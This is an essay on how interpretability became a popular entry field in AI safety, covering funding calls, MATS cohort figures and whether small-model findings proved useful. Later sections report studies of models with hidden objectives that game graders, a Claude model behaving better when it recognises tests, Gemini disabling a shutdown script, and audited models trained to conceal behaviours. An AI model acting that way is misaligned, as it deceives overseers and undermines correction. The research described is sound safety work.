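Training was clearly one of the purposes of the grants to Geiger and Tan. Neither funder said publicly why it chose to train people in interpretability rather than something else. They may have thought the field needed more people because it was important, or seen interpretability as a convenient way to produce safety researchers. The published descriptions fit both explanations.

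The fund explained its $316,000 grant to MATS in June 2022 more fully. Caleb Parikh wrote that junior people had very few opportunities to try alignment research when MATS began, and that the programme was vital in producing new researchers. But this was a reason to fund mentoring in general. The seven mentors at the time included John Wentworth, who works on theory, and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. The grant's short description gives the programme's aim as increasing the number of "alignment theorists". The fund was therefore paying to train newcomers before interpretability became one of its main subjects.

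Grants for tools may have helped more beginners than any stipend. In August 2023, the fund gave Bryce Meyer $50,000 to improve open-source software for mechanistic interpretability. It also gave him $90,000 to spend a year as the main maintainer of TransformerLens, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026). Meyer's work makes a first project easier for everyone who uses the library, but experienced researchers use it too. The first grant's description says it is for AI safety researchers and doesn't mention newcomers.

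### What funders have asked for since

By 2025, Open Philanthropy had become more demanding about interpretability. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, more than two and a half times the total from the 2021 call, for work in 21 research areas. Seven of the areas were about making models more transparent, but Open Philanthropy marked only one of those seven as a favourite. It marked eight favourites in all, including four of the five areas that involve attacking models to find weaknesses.

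Open Philanthropy's favoured transparency area was practical applications. Its stated reason was that real-world uses of interpretability had been limited so far, and that researchers had found few cases where it did better than methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, therefore required applicants in this area to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives. For example, someone who wanted to steer a model by changing its activations would have to check whether a well-written prompt worked as well.

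This requirement is sensible, but it makes a first project harder. In 2021, a newcomer could get a result by finding a new circuit. Under the 2025 rule, they would also need to become good at prompting or fine-tuning, because beating a weak alternative proves very little.

Open Philanthropy was also wary of fashionable topics. It wanted new ways to find features beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach, and it preferred substantially different methods to small improvements in standard scores. It set a high bar for work on designing new, more transparent kinds of model, which it said had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". So at least one funder had noticed that researchers can crowd into a subject because they find it attractive. However, its comment covered only one part of interpretability, and concerned the appeal of an idea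 rather than how easy it is to get started.

Applicants to Open Philanthropy could still propose projects on small models, such as working out everything that a tiny network does, which is within a beginner's means. But they had to explain why researchers would learn something new about neural networks from studying the network, and Open Philanthropy preferred projects with some connection to large language models.

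Beginners could apply in any of the 21 areas, but the call didn't favour them or single out interpretability as the place for them to start. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" a topic, asked for only 300 words at first, and accepted graduate students. However, it seems to have had in mind researchers from other fields who wanted to switch to safety. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and it directed individuals who wanted to build a career in these areas to a separate programme. An unsigned answer about the call, which Granted AI reproduces, advises people without relevant experience to work with a mentor who has it.

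Schmidt Sciences made an even more specific request in 2026, asking for interpretability methods that detect when language models are being deceptive and steer them away from it. The tools have to work in realistic situations, not just on academic tests, and do better than methods that don't use a model's internals. Schmidt Sciences called this a pilot and said that meaningful progress could lead to a much larger investment. The reasons it gave were safety and finding out whether the problem is tractable.

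Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million, lasting one to three years. Even the smallest is about seven times the median interpretability grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Individuals can apply, and successful applicants can get computing power and help from software engineers, according to the listing *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. But a newcomer with one finished project would struggle to justify a $300,000 grant. A junior researcher is much more likely to benefit by joining a team that wins one. Schmidt Sciences also ran a broader call that spring, on understanding and controlling the risks of advanced AI, with grants of up to $5 million.

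Coefficient Giving seems to expect to issue more calls for proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement where junior fellows assess proposals, look for neglected work to fund, and may draft a section of a future call with guidance from their mentor, Jake Mendel. Mendel is a programme officer who lists interpretability among his subjects and previously worked at Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that its list of research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew, so the backgrounds of the people it recruits could affect which research it asks for next.

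## How many newcomers chose interpretability, and where they went

Funders' grant lists partly reflect what newcomers had already decided to study. Some of the earliest counts of their choices come from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety at the French organisation EffiSciences. In August 2023 he argued that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability and too few on other technical subjects. He also doubted that interpretability would do much for safety, but his counts could be accurate even if he was wrong about that.

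### The 2023 figures

In ARENA's June 2023 round, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons, a figure Segerie got from Apart's Esben Kran. Segerie also reported that the students finishing the last three ML4Good bootcamps were all interested in interpretability to begin with.

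One ARENA round is a small sample. The hackathon figure compares participants per event, so interpretability's share of all participants also depends on how many events Apart held on each subject. With equal numbers of events, the share would be 3.12 / 4.12, or 76%. With one interpretability hackathon for every three others, it would be 3.12 / 6.12, or 51%. ML4Good's students had just spent about a week with teachers who liked the subject, and Segerie admitted that he had directed too many people to it.

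MATS fellows were further along than these beginners, and a smaller share of them seem to have chosen interpretability. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that a fifth of that summer's final projects were on mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Some of the remaining projects may have been on other kinds of interpretability, but the total share was probably still far below ARENA's 88%. Interpretability was therefore most popular among people doing their first projects, as one would expect if it attracted them partly because it was easy to enter.

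### Why beginners picked it

The organiser of that ARENA round replied that Segerie had misunderstood the projects. The organiser said they were mainly meant to give participants practice in engineering and teamwork, and that nobody expected them to produce impressive safety research. The organiser thought participants gravitated to interpretability because they spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work on it.

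The organiser also said that ARENA hadn't originally pushed people towards safety projects. Redwood had taken a similar approach at an earlier bootcamp where, as far as the organiser remembered, every suggested project was either mechanistic interpretability or unrelated to safety, so anyone who wanted a safety project from the list had to choose interpretability. The 14 projects out of 16 may reflect the projects suggested as much as what beginners preferred. Ease of entry may also have mattered, since organisers have good reason to suggest projects that a beginner can finish before the course ends.

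Another reader told Segerie that interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could productively work on. If so, ease of entry would be the main cause, though the claim was more plausible in 2023, before other fields became as easy to enter.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn. He thought so many people worked on it mainly because they didn't see equally promising alternatives. Although he strongly disagreed with most of Segerie's case, he agreed that, going by Segerie's numbers, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

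### MATS's decision to rebalance

Interpretability's share at MATS rose sharply in winter 2023–24. Of the talks fellows gave at the end of the programme, 52% featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability talks took up the whole first day of the two-day event. MATS later put interpretability at 44% of the cohort's research, or about 28 of the 63 fellows. Ten of those 28 were in Nanda's stream, so one mentor's decision to take a large group accounted for over a third of them.

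MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. It said it would reduce that share in the next programme and increase the shares for evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are).

One reason for caution was that MATS was large relative to the field, so it might steer the field unintentionally if it supported too many mentors with the same style of research. It took about 60 fellows at a time, and it estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. The 28 interpretability fellows equalled between 5% and 6% of the field, and MATS ran two programmes a year. It also chose its mentors before finding fellows to suit them, so its choice of mentors largely determined what newcomers could work on.

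For summer 2024, MATS planned to cut interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Evaluations and demonstrations would barely change, from 18% to 17%, despite the promise to increase them. Interpretability would still be the largest subject, and MATS said it attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors. MATS was limiting its most popular subject because it thought a different mix would be better for safety. That is fairly good evidence that newcomers were keener on interpretability than people with an overview of the field thought they should be.

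Some readers thought MATS was changing too slowly. One counted about 8 interpretability mentors out of 23 in winter 2023-24 and 11 out of 39 in summer 2024, a fall from 35% to 28%. Nanda pointed out that counting fellows makes more sense, since some mentors take many more than others. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* was more worried about policy work, which many people in AI safety had come to see as more important than they had expected. The commenter suggested that MATS's slowness to change could result in a disproportionate number of fellows wanting to join the companies building the largest models.

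### Shares in later cohorts

MATS has published figures for several later cohorts, but it has counted different things each time. The table has no figure for winter 2024–25.

| MATS cohort | Interpretability's share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 20%, mechanistic only | Final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 52%, or 37% mechanistic only | Talks |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | Fellows' research |
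| Summer 2024 | 35% | Planned research |
| Summer 2025 | 15% | Posters |
| Winter 2026 | 26% | Probably mentors |
| Summer 2026 | 24% | Empirical streams, without Nanda's |

The summer 2025 share comes from the online project gallery of MATS (2025). Of its 71 posters, 11 were in the interpretability track, 21 in oversight and control, and 14 in evaluations. Counting people gives about the same share for interpretability, since its posters had 16 authors and the cohort had 98 fellows. Half of those 16 worked under Nanda.

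The track labels are a rough guide to what people did. At least four posters in other tracks also studied a model's activations or weights, including one on whether a model can learn to evade monitors that read its activations. Counting those four raises interpretability's share to 21%. But one of the interpretability posters used language models to look for biases in the models that score answers during training, which doesn't require looking inside a model.

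The winter 2026 share comes from an interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He put evaluations at 27%, interpretability at 26%, and oversight and control at 18%. The interviewer had asked about mentors, but Kidd didn't say what he was counting, so interpretability's apparent recovery from 15% to 26% may come from a change in what was counted.

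Even with these problems, interpretability clearly lost its dominant position at MATS. The number of interpretability fellows also seems to have fallen, or at least not grown, while the programme expanded. MATS had about 28 in winter 2023–24 and 16 in summer 2025. MATS (2026) reports 87 fellows in total for winter 2026, so a 26% share for interpretability would be about 23 people.

MATS staff used to decide this mix themselves, but Kidd says in the interview that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and leaders of organisations now rates the people who apply to be mentors, and that its ratings mostly decide which subjects get places. MATS then adds some mentors for variety, because it thinks the committee may be biased. Governance's share has stayed about the same for two years, which Kidd attributes partly to the committee's relatively low ratings for it and partly to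 the existence of other governance fellowships.

MATS set the number of places, so these shares don't show what newcomers would have chosen for themselves. Applications are better evidence of that. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) groups the summer 2026 streams that do empirical research, excluding Nanda's because he selects fellows separately.

| Kind of stream | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Share of applicants ranked by a stream |
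|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the most applicants per stream and was the hardest of the three to get into. But only about 600 people reached this stage on the empirical track, so most of them probably applied to more than one kind of stream. By 2026, many newcomers at this level were apparently willing to work on several subjects, a big change from a course where 14 of 16 groups picked the same one.

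The interpretability mentors also cared much more about mathematics. With an applicant's other scores held equal, a maths score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that an interpretability stream would rank them by about 3.2. The figure was about 1.2 for control and oversight, and 0.9, or practically no effect, for evaluations. The interpretability estimate is imprecise because it comes from 325 applicants, of whom at most 41 were ranked. Still, it suggests that interpretability can be easy to start but, outside Nanda's stream, harder to continue in without strong mathematics than other safety subjects are.

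### The honeypot argument

Segerie saw some benefit in interpretability's popularity. He called it a honeypot for junior researchers because it attracts technical people to AI safety, and he used it in his own classes for this reason. But he thought most of these people should then work on something else, unless they had a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. His preferred alternatives included technical work for AI governance, attacks that expose weaknesses in models, and explaining AI risks to the public.

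If he's right, ease of entry could be good for AI safety even if interpretability were of little use. But that would happen only if interpretability brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, and enough of them then left interpretability for something better. Segerie also saw a downside. Interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and he had seen people try hard, get rejected and lose motivation.

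Some evidence suggests that interpretability helps with recruitment. When ARENA asked participants how the course had changed their views, some had become keener on interpretability and some less keen, but they were much more consistently positive about technical safety research as a whole. This fits the honeypot argument well, since the course seems to have interested people in the field even when it put them off interpretability. However, they had already signed up for an AI safety course, so something else must have attracted them first.

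MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have been doing without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. About 24% said they would have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. Even though this was the cohort with the most interpretability, only 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. MATS didn't report how many of those were interpretability fellows.

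A general AI safety course can also recruit people. The organisers of one such course traced 342 former participants and found that the number working roughly full-time on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123 in about two years. Twenty of the 105 additional people had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers believed that most of those 20 wouldn't have entered the field without the course. The organisers were judging their own course, but their account makes it harder to argue that AI safety needs interpretability to attract newcomers.

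### What MATS alumni did next

To test whether people leave interpretability for something better, we would need to know what they first worked on and what they do now. The surveys of MATS alumni mostly cover only their current work.

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on making AI more capable, though MATS later learnt of two more from the same programmes.

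People who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the true figure would be 78% of the 46% who responded, or 36% of all alumni. If all of them were, it would be 90%. The true figure is probably in between, and even 36% would be respectable for a short programme.

But the survey can't settle Segerie's argument, because it counts interpretability as alignment work. Someone who began with circuits and never left would count as a success, and so would someone who moved to AI control, but Segerie would be pleased only with the second. The survey also ends too early, before the winter when interpretability took up nearly half of MATS's research. MATS did note that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to continue with research. This is slight evidence against the honeypot argument,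 since it suggests that many people stayed in interpretability.

More recent figures have the same limitation. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It names six of these start-ups, and at least three (Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs) work on interpretability. Founding an organisation is a strong commitment to a subject, so these founders, at least, didn't treat interpretability as just a way into other work.

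MATS (2026) also analysed a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 replies. The survey is less useful for measuring employment because the analysis gives inconsistent figures. In the table, the share working at AI safety organisations is between 83% and 100% for every cohort, but in the written conclusions it is 50% to 80% or more.

We can use the same survey for a crude comparison by subject, with the winter 2023–24 cohort standing for interpretability. Ten people from that cohort or its extension replied. All ten had published since MATS, and seven had a paper at a leading conference, compared with 22 of 63 (35%) in the other cohorts from summer 2023 to winter 2024–25. Ten people are far too few to rely on, especially since successful people are more likely to reply, and over half of the cohort's research wasn't on interpretability.

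We have better evidence that people from that winter produced finished work. Thirty-six of them continued into a four-month extension, and the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 75% published a paper, forum post or code. Of those who published, 57% had work accepted at a conference. This makes it less likely that an interpretability-heavy cohort was just playing with puzzles, but it doesn't show what any of them did afterwards.

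MATS could probably answer the question with records it already has. It knows which project each fellow did and has tried to find out where its alumni work. Comparing fellows who started in interpretability with those who started in evaluations or control would show whether the interpretability group leaves AI safety less often, and how many of them switch research areas.

### People who changed subject

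Without those records, the best evidence is individual cases. Segerie, for example, had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. By 2023 he favoured governance and outreach, and his own career is a good example of the route he recommends.

Before joining MATS, Adam Karvonen did independent interpretability research, including a paper on a language model trained to play chess, according to MATS's *Adam Karvonen*. In summer 2025, MATS listed his project in the evaluations track. He was training models to report on themselves, and was also working with security researchers on ways to verify a model's computations. That work still involves understanding models, so he moved only partly away from interpretability.

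Lisa Thiergart, whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported to publish research on steering models, moved further from interpretability. By summer 2025 she was mentoring a MATS project on how AI companies could protect their models from attacks by governments. Alexander Turner, another of the fund's interpretability grantees, supervised three projects that summer in the oversight and control track, all on how training can teach models to cheat or hide their reasoning. Turner was already an established researcher, so his case is better evidence of whether skills transfer than of what beginners do.

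People also move in the other direction. The organiser who defended ARENA's projects ran the course and then joined Nanda's stream at MATS. Arthur Conmy, who worked on circuits around the time of REMIX, went to Google DeepMind and was still mentoring interpretability projects in 2025.

Some newcomers may change subject before they have properly begun. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* reports that in the summer 2025 round, five people who took part only in the exploration phase of Nanda's stream found other MATS mentors as a result. If those mentors worked on other subjects, interpretability attracted five people who moved to other work within a few weeks, but the announcement doesn't list the mentors' subjects.

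It has also become harder to say who has left interpretability. MATS now describes Nanda's stream as including work on weak points in other areas of safety, such as using interpretability to stop models realising they are being tested. Two of his summer 2025 fellows did this, using steering to make models behave during a test as they would in normal use. MATS counted them under interpretability, although they were working on a problem in evaluations.

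## Whether findings from small models proved useful for safety

Those two fellows applied a simple interpretability tool to a practical safety problem. Most earlier work on small models aimed to understand them, and researchers hoped that uses would follow. To judge whether uses did follow, we can check whether each well-known finding held in larger models, and whether using it then worked better than a simpler method on a safety task.

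### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are probably the best-known discovery from very small language models. Anthropic's researchers found them in models with two layers, then made a much bigger claim. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts better as it reads more of a text, which they measured as

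score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, scored how much each gained from extra text in its context, and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, in every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed suddenly and the score improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the in-context learning. For large models they had mostly correlations, as they acknowledged.

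Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They used the more common meaning of in-context learning, giving a model ten worked examples of a task and asking it to solve a new case. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which turn the examples into a compact representation of the task. Some heads do both to some degree, so when the researchers switched off the leading heads of one kind, they left on any that were also in the top 2% of the other kind.

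In models with over a billion parameters, removing the induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads chosen at random, while removing the function vector heads did a lot. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally. A student who studied only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

Induction heads still have an effect in larger models, but their importance depends on the task. They had more effect than function vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' score in models above 345 million weights, though the gap shrank as models grew. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching them off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences, and badly impaired a model with 3 billion.

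There is no well-known case of induction heads helping with a safety task. Olsson and colleagues hoped that studying how these heads form would help people anticipate dangerous abilities that appear abruptly in training. Segerie objected that anyone measuring a model's loss would already see the jump. He's right that they could detect it that way, though knowing what caused one jump might help someone predict another.

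### The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Small models lack some abilities, so researchers can study those abilities only in large ones. In Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, for example, the model with 7 billion weights picked the right letter on 26% of questions in the multiple-choice test MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the model with 70 billion managed 68%. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the larger model gets from the right answer to the right letter, but not how it knows the answer.

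The usual interpretability techniques worked on Chinchilla when it answered multiple-choice questions. Of its roughly 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Copying the activations of those 45 from one question into another mostly made the model give the letter that was correct for the first question. The most interesting heads attended to the labels A to D and copied the correct one to the output.

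The researchers found it harder to determine what these heads detected. They guessed that it was something like "the third item in a list", which should work whatever the items are called. When random capital letters replaced A to D, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the numbers 1 to 4 replaced them, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore responded partly to an item's position in the list and partly to the letters A, B, C and D.

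This is good evidence that a beginner's methods can work on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small, but much weaker evidence that the resulting explanations are reliable. The researchers also didn't try to use their explanations for a safety task. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the paper, later became less excited about working out circuits for simple tasks by hand. He thought such projects kept applying the same well-tested techniques instead of extending what interpretability can do.

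### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders looked more promising because they didn't require a researcher to pick a neat task first. An autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the f's are zero for any given activation. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active features. It doesn't directly reward features for making sense to people or for being useful.

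In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and colleagues, some of them paid by the Long-Term Future Fund, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million weights. The features the autoencoders found were easier to describe than individual neurons. Within a year Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, and many of the resulting features matched recognisable concepts.

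Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to get better reconstructions from fewer features. The team later said this work had taught it little about whether the features were any good. In early 2025 it published a direct test, in which Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users with harmful intentions from the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

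Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

harm score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

The alternative probe did the same with a few autoencoder features. The researchers expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a small set of meaningful features should leave less room for learning accidental patterns.

They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test were new. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

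The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The reconstruction also lost some of the relevant information, since a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts.

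The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found problems of this kind using simpler methods. In that paper's tests, adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement.

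After these results, Google DeepMind's team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing experiment was a poor reason to single out autoencoders for criticism. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, and that someone who uses a linear probe only to sort prompts isn't really doing interpretability. He thought the result should instead lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other attempts to use autoencoders had failed, and he thought good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if the method were as powerful as people had hoped.

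Later evidence supports Nanda's doubts about the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to split up than artificial data, but in this test our ignorance of what a model represents could not explain the failure.

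### Anthropic's search for a hidden objective

Marks thought investigating a model's motives was a fairer test, and he had helped set up such a test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have the hidden aim of doing whatever the automatic graders used in training would score highly, including things they rewarded by mistake. The model put chocolate in recipes and asked for tips, among dozens of other habits. In early 2025, four teams who didn't know its aim tried to work it out, and three succeeded. Sparse autoencoders were among the methods they used.

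The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the team that failed could only chat with the model. The training data included documents that described the graders' mistakes, and an investigator without them would have had a much harder job. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had proved a good alternative to autoencoders in this game. He took this mainly as a reason to think interpretability was less necessary than he had supposed.

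### False discoveries and short projects

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability shares a problem with a 2009 neuroscience study and also has a worse one. In that study, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance.

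In one study, researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, so that it had learnt nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract plausible features from random networks, and causal methods to extract plausible circuits.

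The worse problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. A model may have more than one internal route to an answer, each sufficient on its own, and a small change in the experiment can lead researchers to a different one. Correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't fix this. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which alternative explanation they are testing against and how uncertain they are. They consider comparison with a randomised network a useful but very weak test.

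A large number of short projects doesn't necessarily make the literature less reliable. Suppose newcomers test 100 ideas, 10 of which are right, and their tests detect 80% of the right ideas and wrongly support 5% of the others. They will report 8 true findings and 4 or 5 false ones, so about 36% of their findings will be false. Doubling the number of projects would double both kinds of findings and leave that percentage the same.

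False findings become more common if each newcomer tries several analyses and reports whichever one works. With five independent attempts per idea, nearly all of the 10 right ideas would pass, but so would about 20 of the 90 wrong ones, and two-thirds of the findings would be false. A weekend or a two-week sprint leaves little time to catch the false ones, but the low cost of experiments helps with checking, since repeating one in GPT-2 small on a randomised copy of the model costs about another cent.

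The experience of Kantamneni and Engels, who worked in Nanda's MATS stream, suggests that extra time matters. They first published a more favourable account of autoencoder probes, then kept looking for better baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a strong alternative. If they had stopped after the first version, the field would have been slightly worse off, with one more encouraging result that didn't hold up.

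### Segerie's case and two replies

In 2023, Segerie went through a list of 20 ways Nanda thought interpretability might improve safety, and argued that most of these benefits could be achieved more directly by other means. People had found ways to make GPT models misbehave by prompting them, without looking inside. He thought companies that wanted to cooperate on safety would benefit more from governance and from talking to experts. To study deception, he would rather build models that deceive on purpose, check their answers for consistency, or read their written reasoning.

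He particularly doubted that researchers could find deception by listing everything a model represents. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model with the goal of using one or to a model that can recognise one in a photograph. Many methods also begin by comparing good behaviour with bad, so the researcher must already have found the bad behaviour.

The probe for planted vulnerabilities partly addresses this last point. Its makers built it by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to simple questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples of the vulnerable code. But this was an easy case because they had planted the behaviour themselves. Segerie later became somewhat more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which have since proved to be one of the field's weaker tools.

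Shah replied that interpretability could create new options for other safety methods. In debate, for example, two AI models argue in front of a human judge. If each could make checkable claims about what the other was thinking about, the judge could consider those claims as well as the arguments. Interpretability might also identify which consideration a model's decision depends on, so that testers could construct a case where the model gets it wrong. It might also help investigators work out why a model had done something alarming. Shah didn't plan his research backwards from these uses, because he thought it was too hard to predict what would be possible in a few years. But he wanted researchers to try practical tasks, since someone who has misunderstood a model will usually fail at them.

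Ngo defended the research by arguing that nobody can judge basic science by its planned uses. The first people to study electricity couldn't have listed its applications, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Segerie answered that this argument would support almost any research, so people still have to compare the merits of each field.

Segerie makes the stronger case in that exchange about how to choose between fields. Ngo gives a reason to support some curiosity-driven work, but doesn't say how much, or why it should study a small language model. Shah's reply is easier to check because we can look at whether new options have appeared, and at least one had by late 2025.

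### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. This result was misleading because the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector may also have contained something that encouraged bad behaviour, but the intervention gave the testers information that they couldn't easily have got by rewriting the tests.

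Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used this as its leading example in December 2025, when it announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Under its new approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability, researchers start with a real problem in making advanced AI safe, then find a task on today's models that would show whether they are making progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

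The team had followed its own advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that what looked like an attempt to survive came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

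The team explicitly left GPT-2 small off its list of good places to find interesting results, because the most capable models may not share its quirks. The team said projects on such models can still be excellent, but they need an especially convincing link to a real problem. A beginner can still learn patching on GPT-2 small, but has less reason to expect anyone to need the result. The team also recommended that early-stage researchers choose a provisional practical task and reconsider it after a few days.

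The new approach may not be more expensive for newcomers, because prompting and probing need little computing power. The team thought this was an advantage for people outside the big companies. Finding strong alternatives to compare against is harder, as with Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

The team claimed that interpretability researchers have skills and tools that transfer well to other safety problems. Some careers support this. Kantamneni went from testing autoencoders under Nanda to jointly leading work on Anthropic's most ambitious interpretability method of 2026. Karvonen, who had studied a small chess-playing model, led the work on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But both are unusually successful, and the right comparison is with someone equally able who started in evaluations. In the Gemini case, the useful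 skill was careful experimentation, which people can learn in almost any empirical science.

Ngo objected that too many safety researchers were aiming for small improvements and had given up on understanding intelligence. He thought insisting on a practical purpose would have been a poor guide for Newton or Darwin. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda's team accepted that it might be giving up some breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to continue doing basic science. But the team thought researchers already did too much curiosity-driven work, because so many of them enjoy it.

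Another critic worried that pragmatic interpretability has the disadvantages of two approaches. Its researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they are judged against people who skip that work. A project that found something true about a model might then end because prompting scored better. Nanda's team had a partial answer, that the practical task can itself test understanding, such as by having researchers predict what a model will do after an intervention. That works if the researchers who choose the tasks include some of this kind.

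### The audits of 2026

The largest comparison of interpretability with simpler methods came out two months later. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours from Llama 3.3 70B. They combined 14 behaviours, including flattering users and being secretly loyal to a country, with two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

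| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the agent starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

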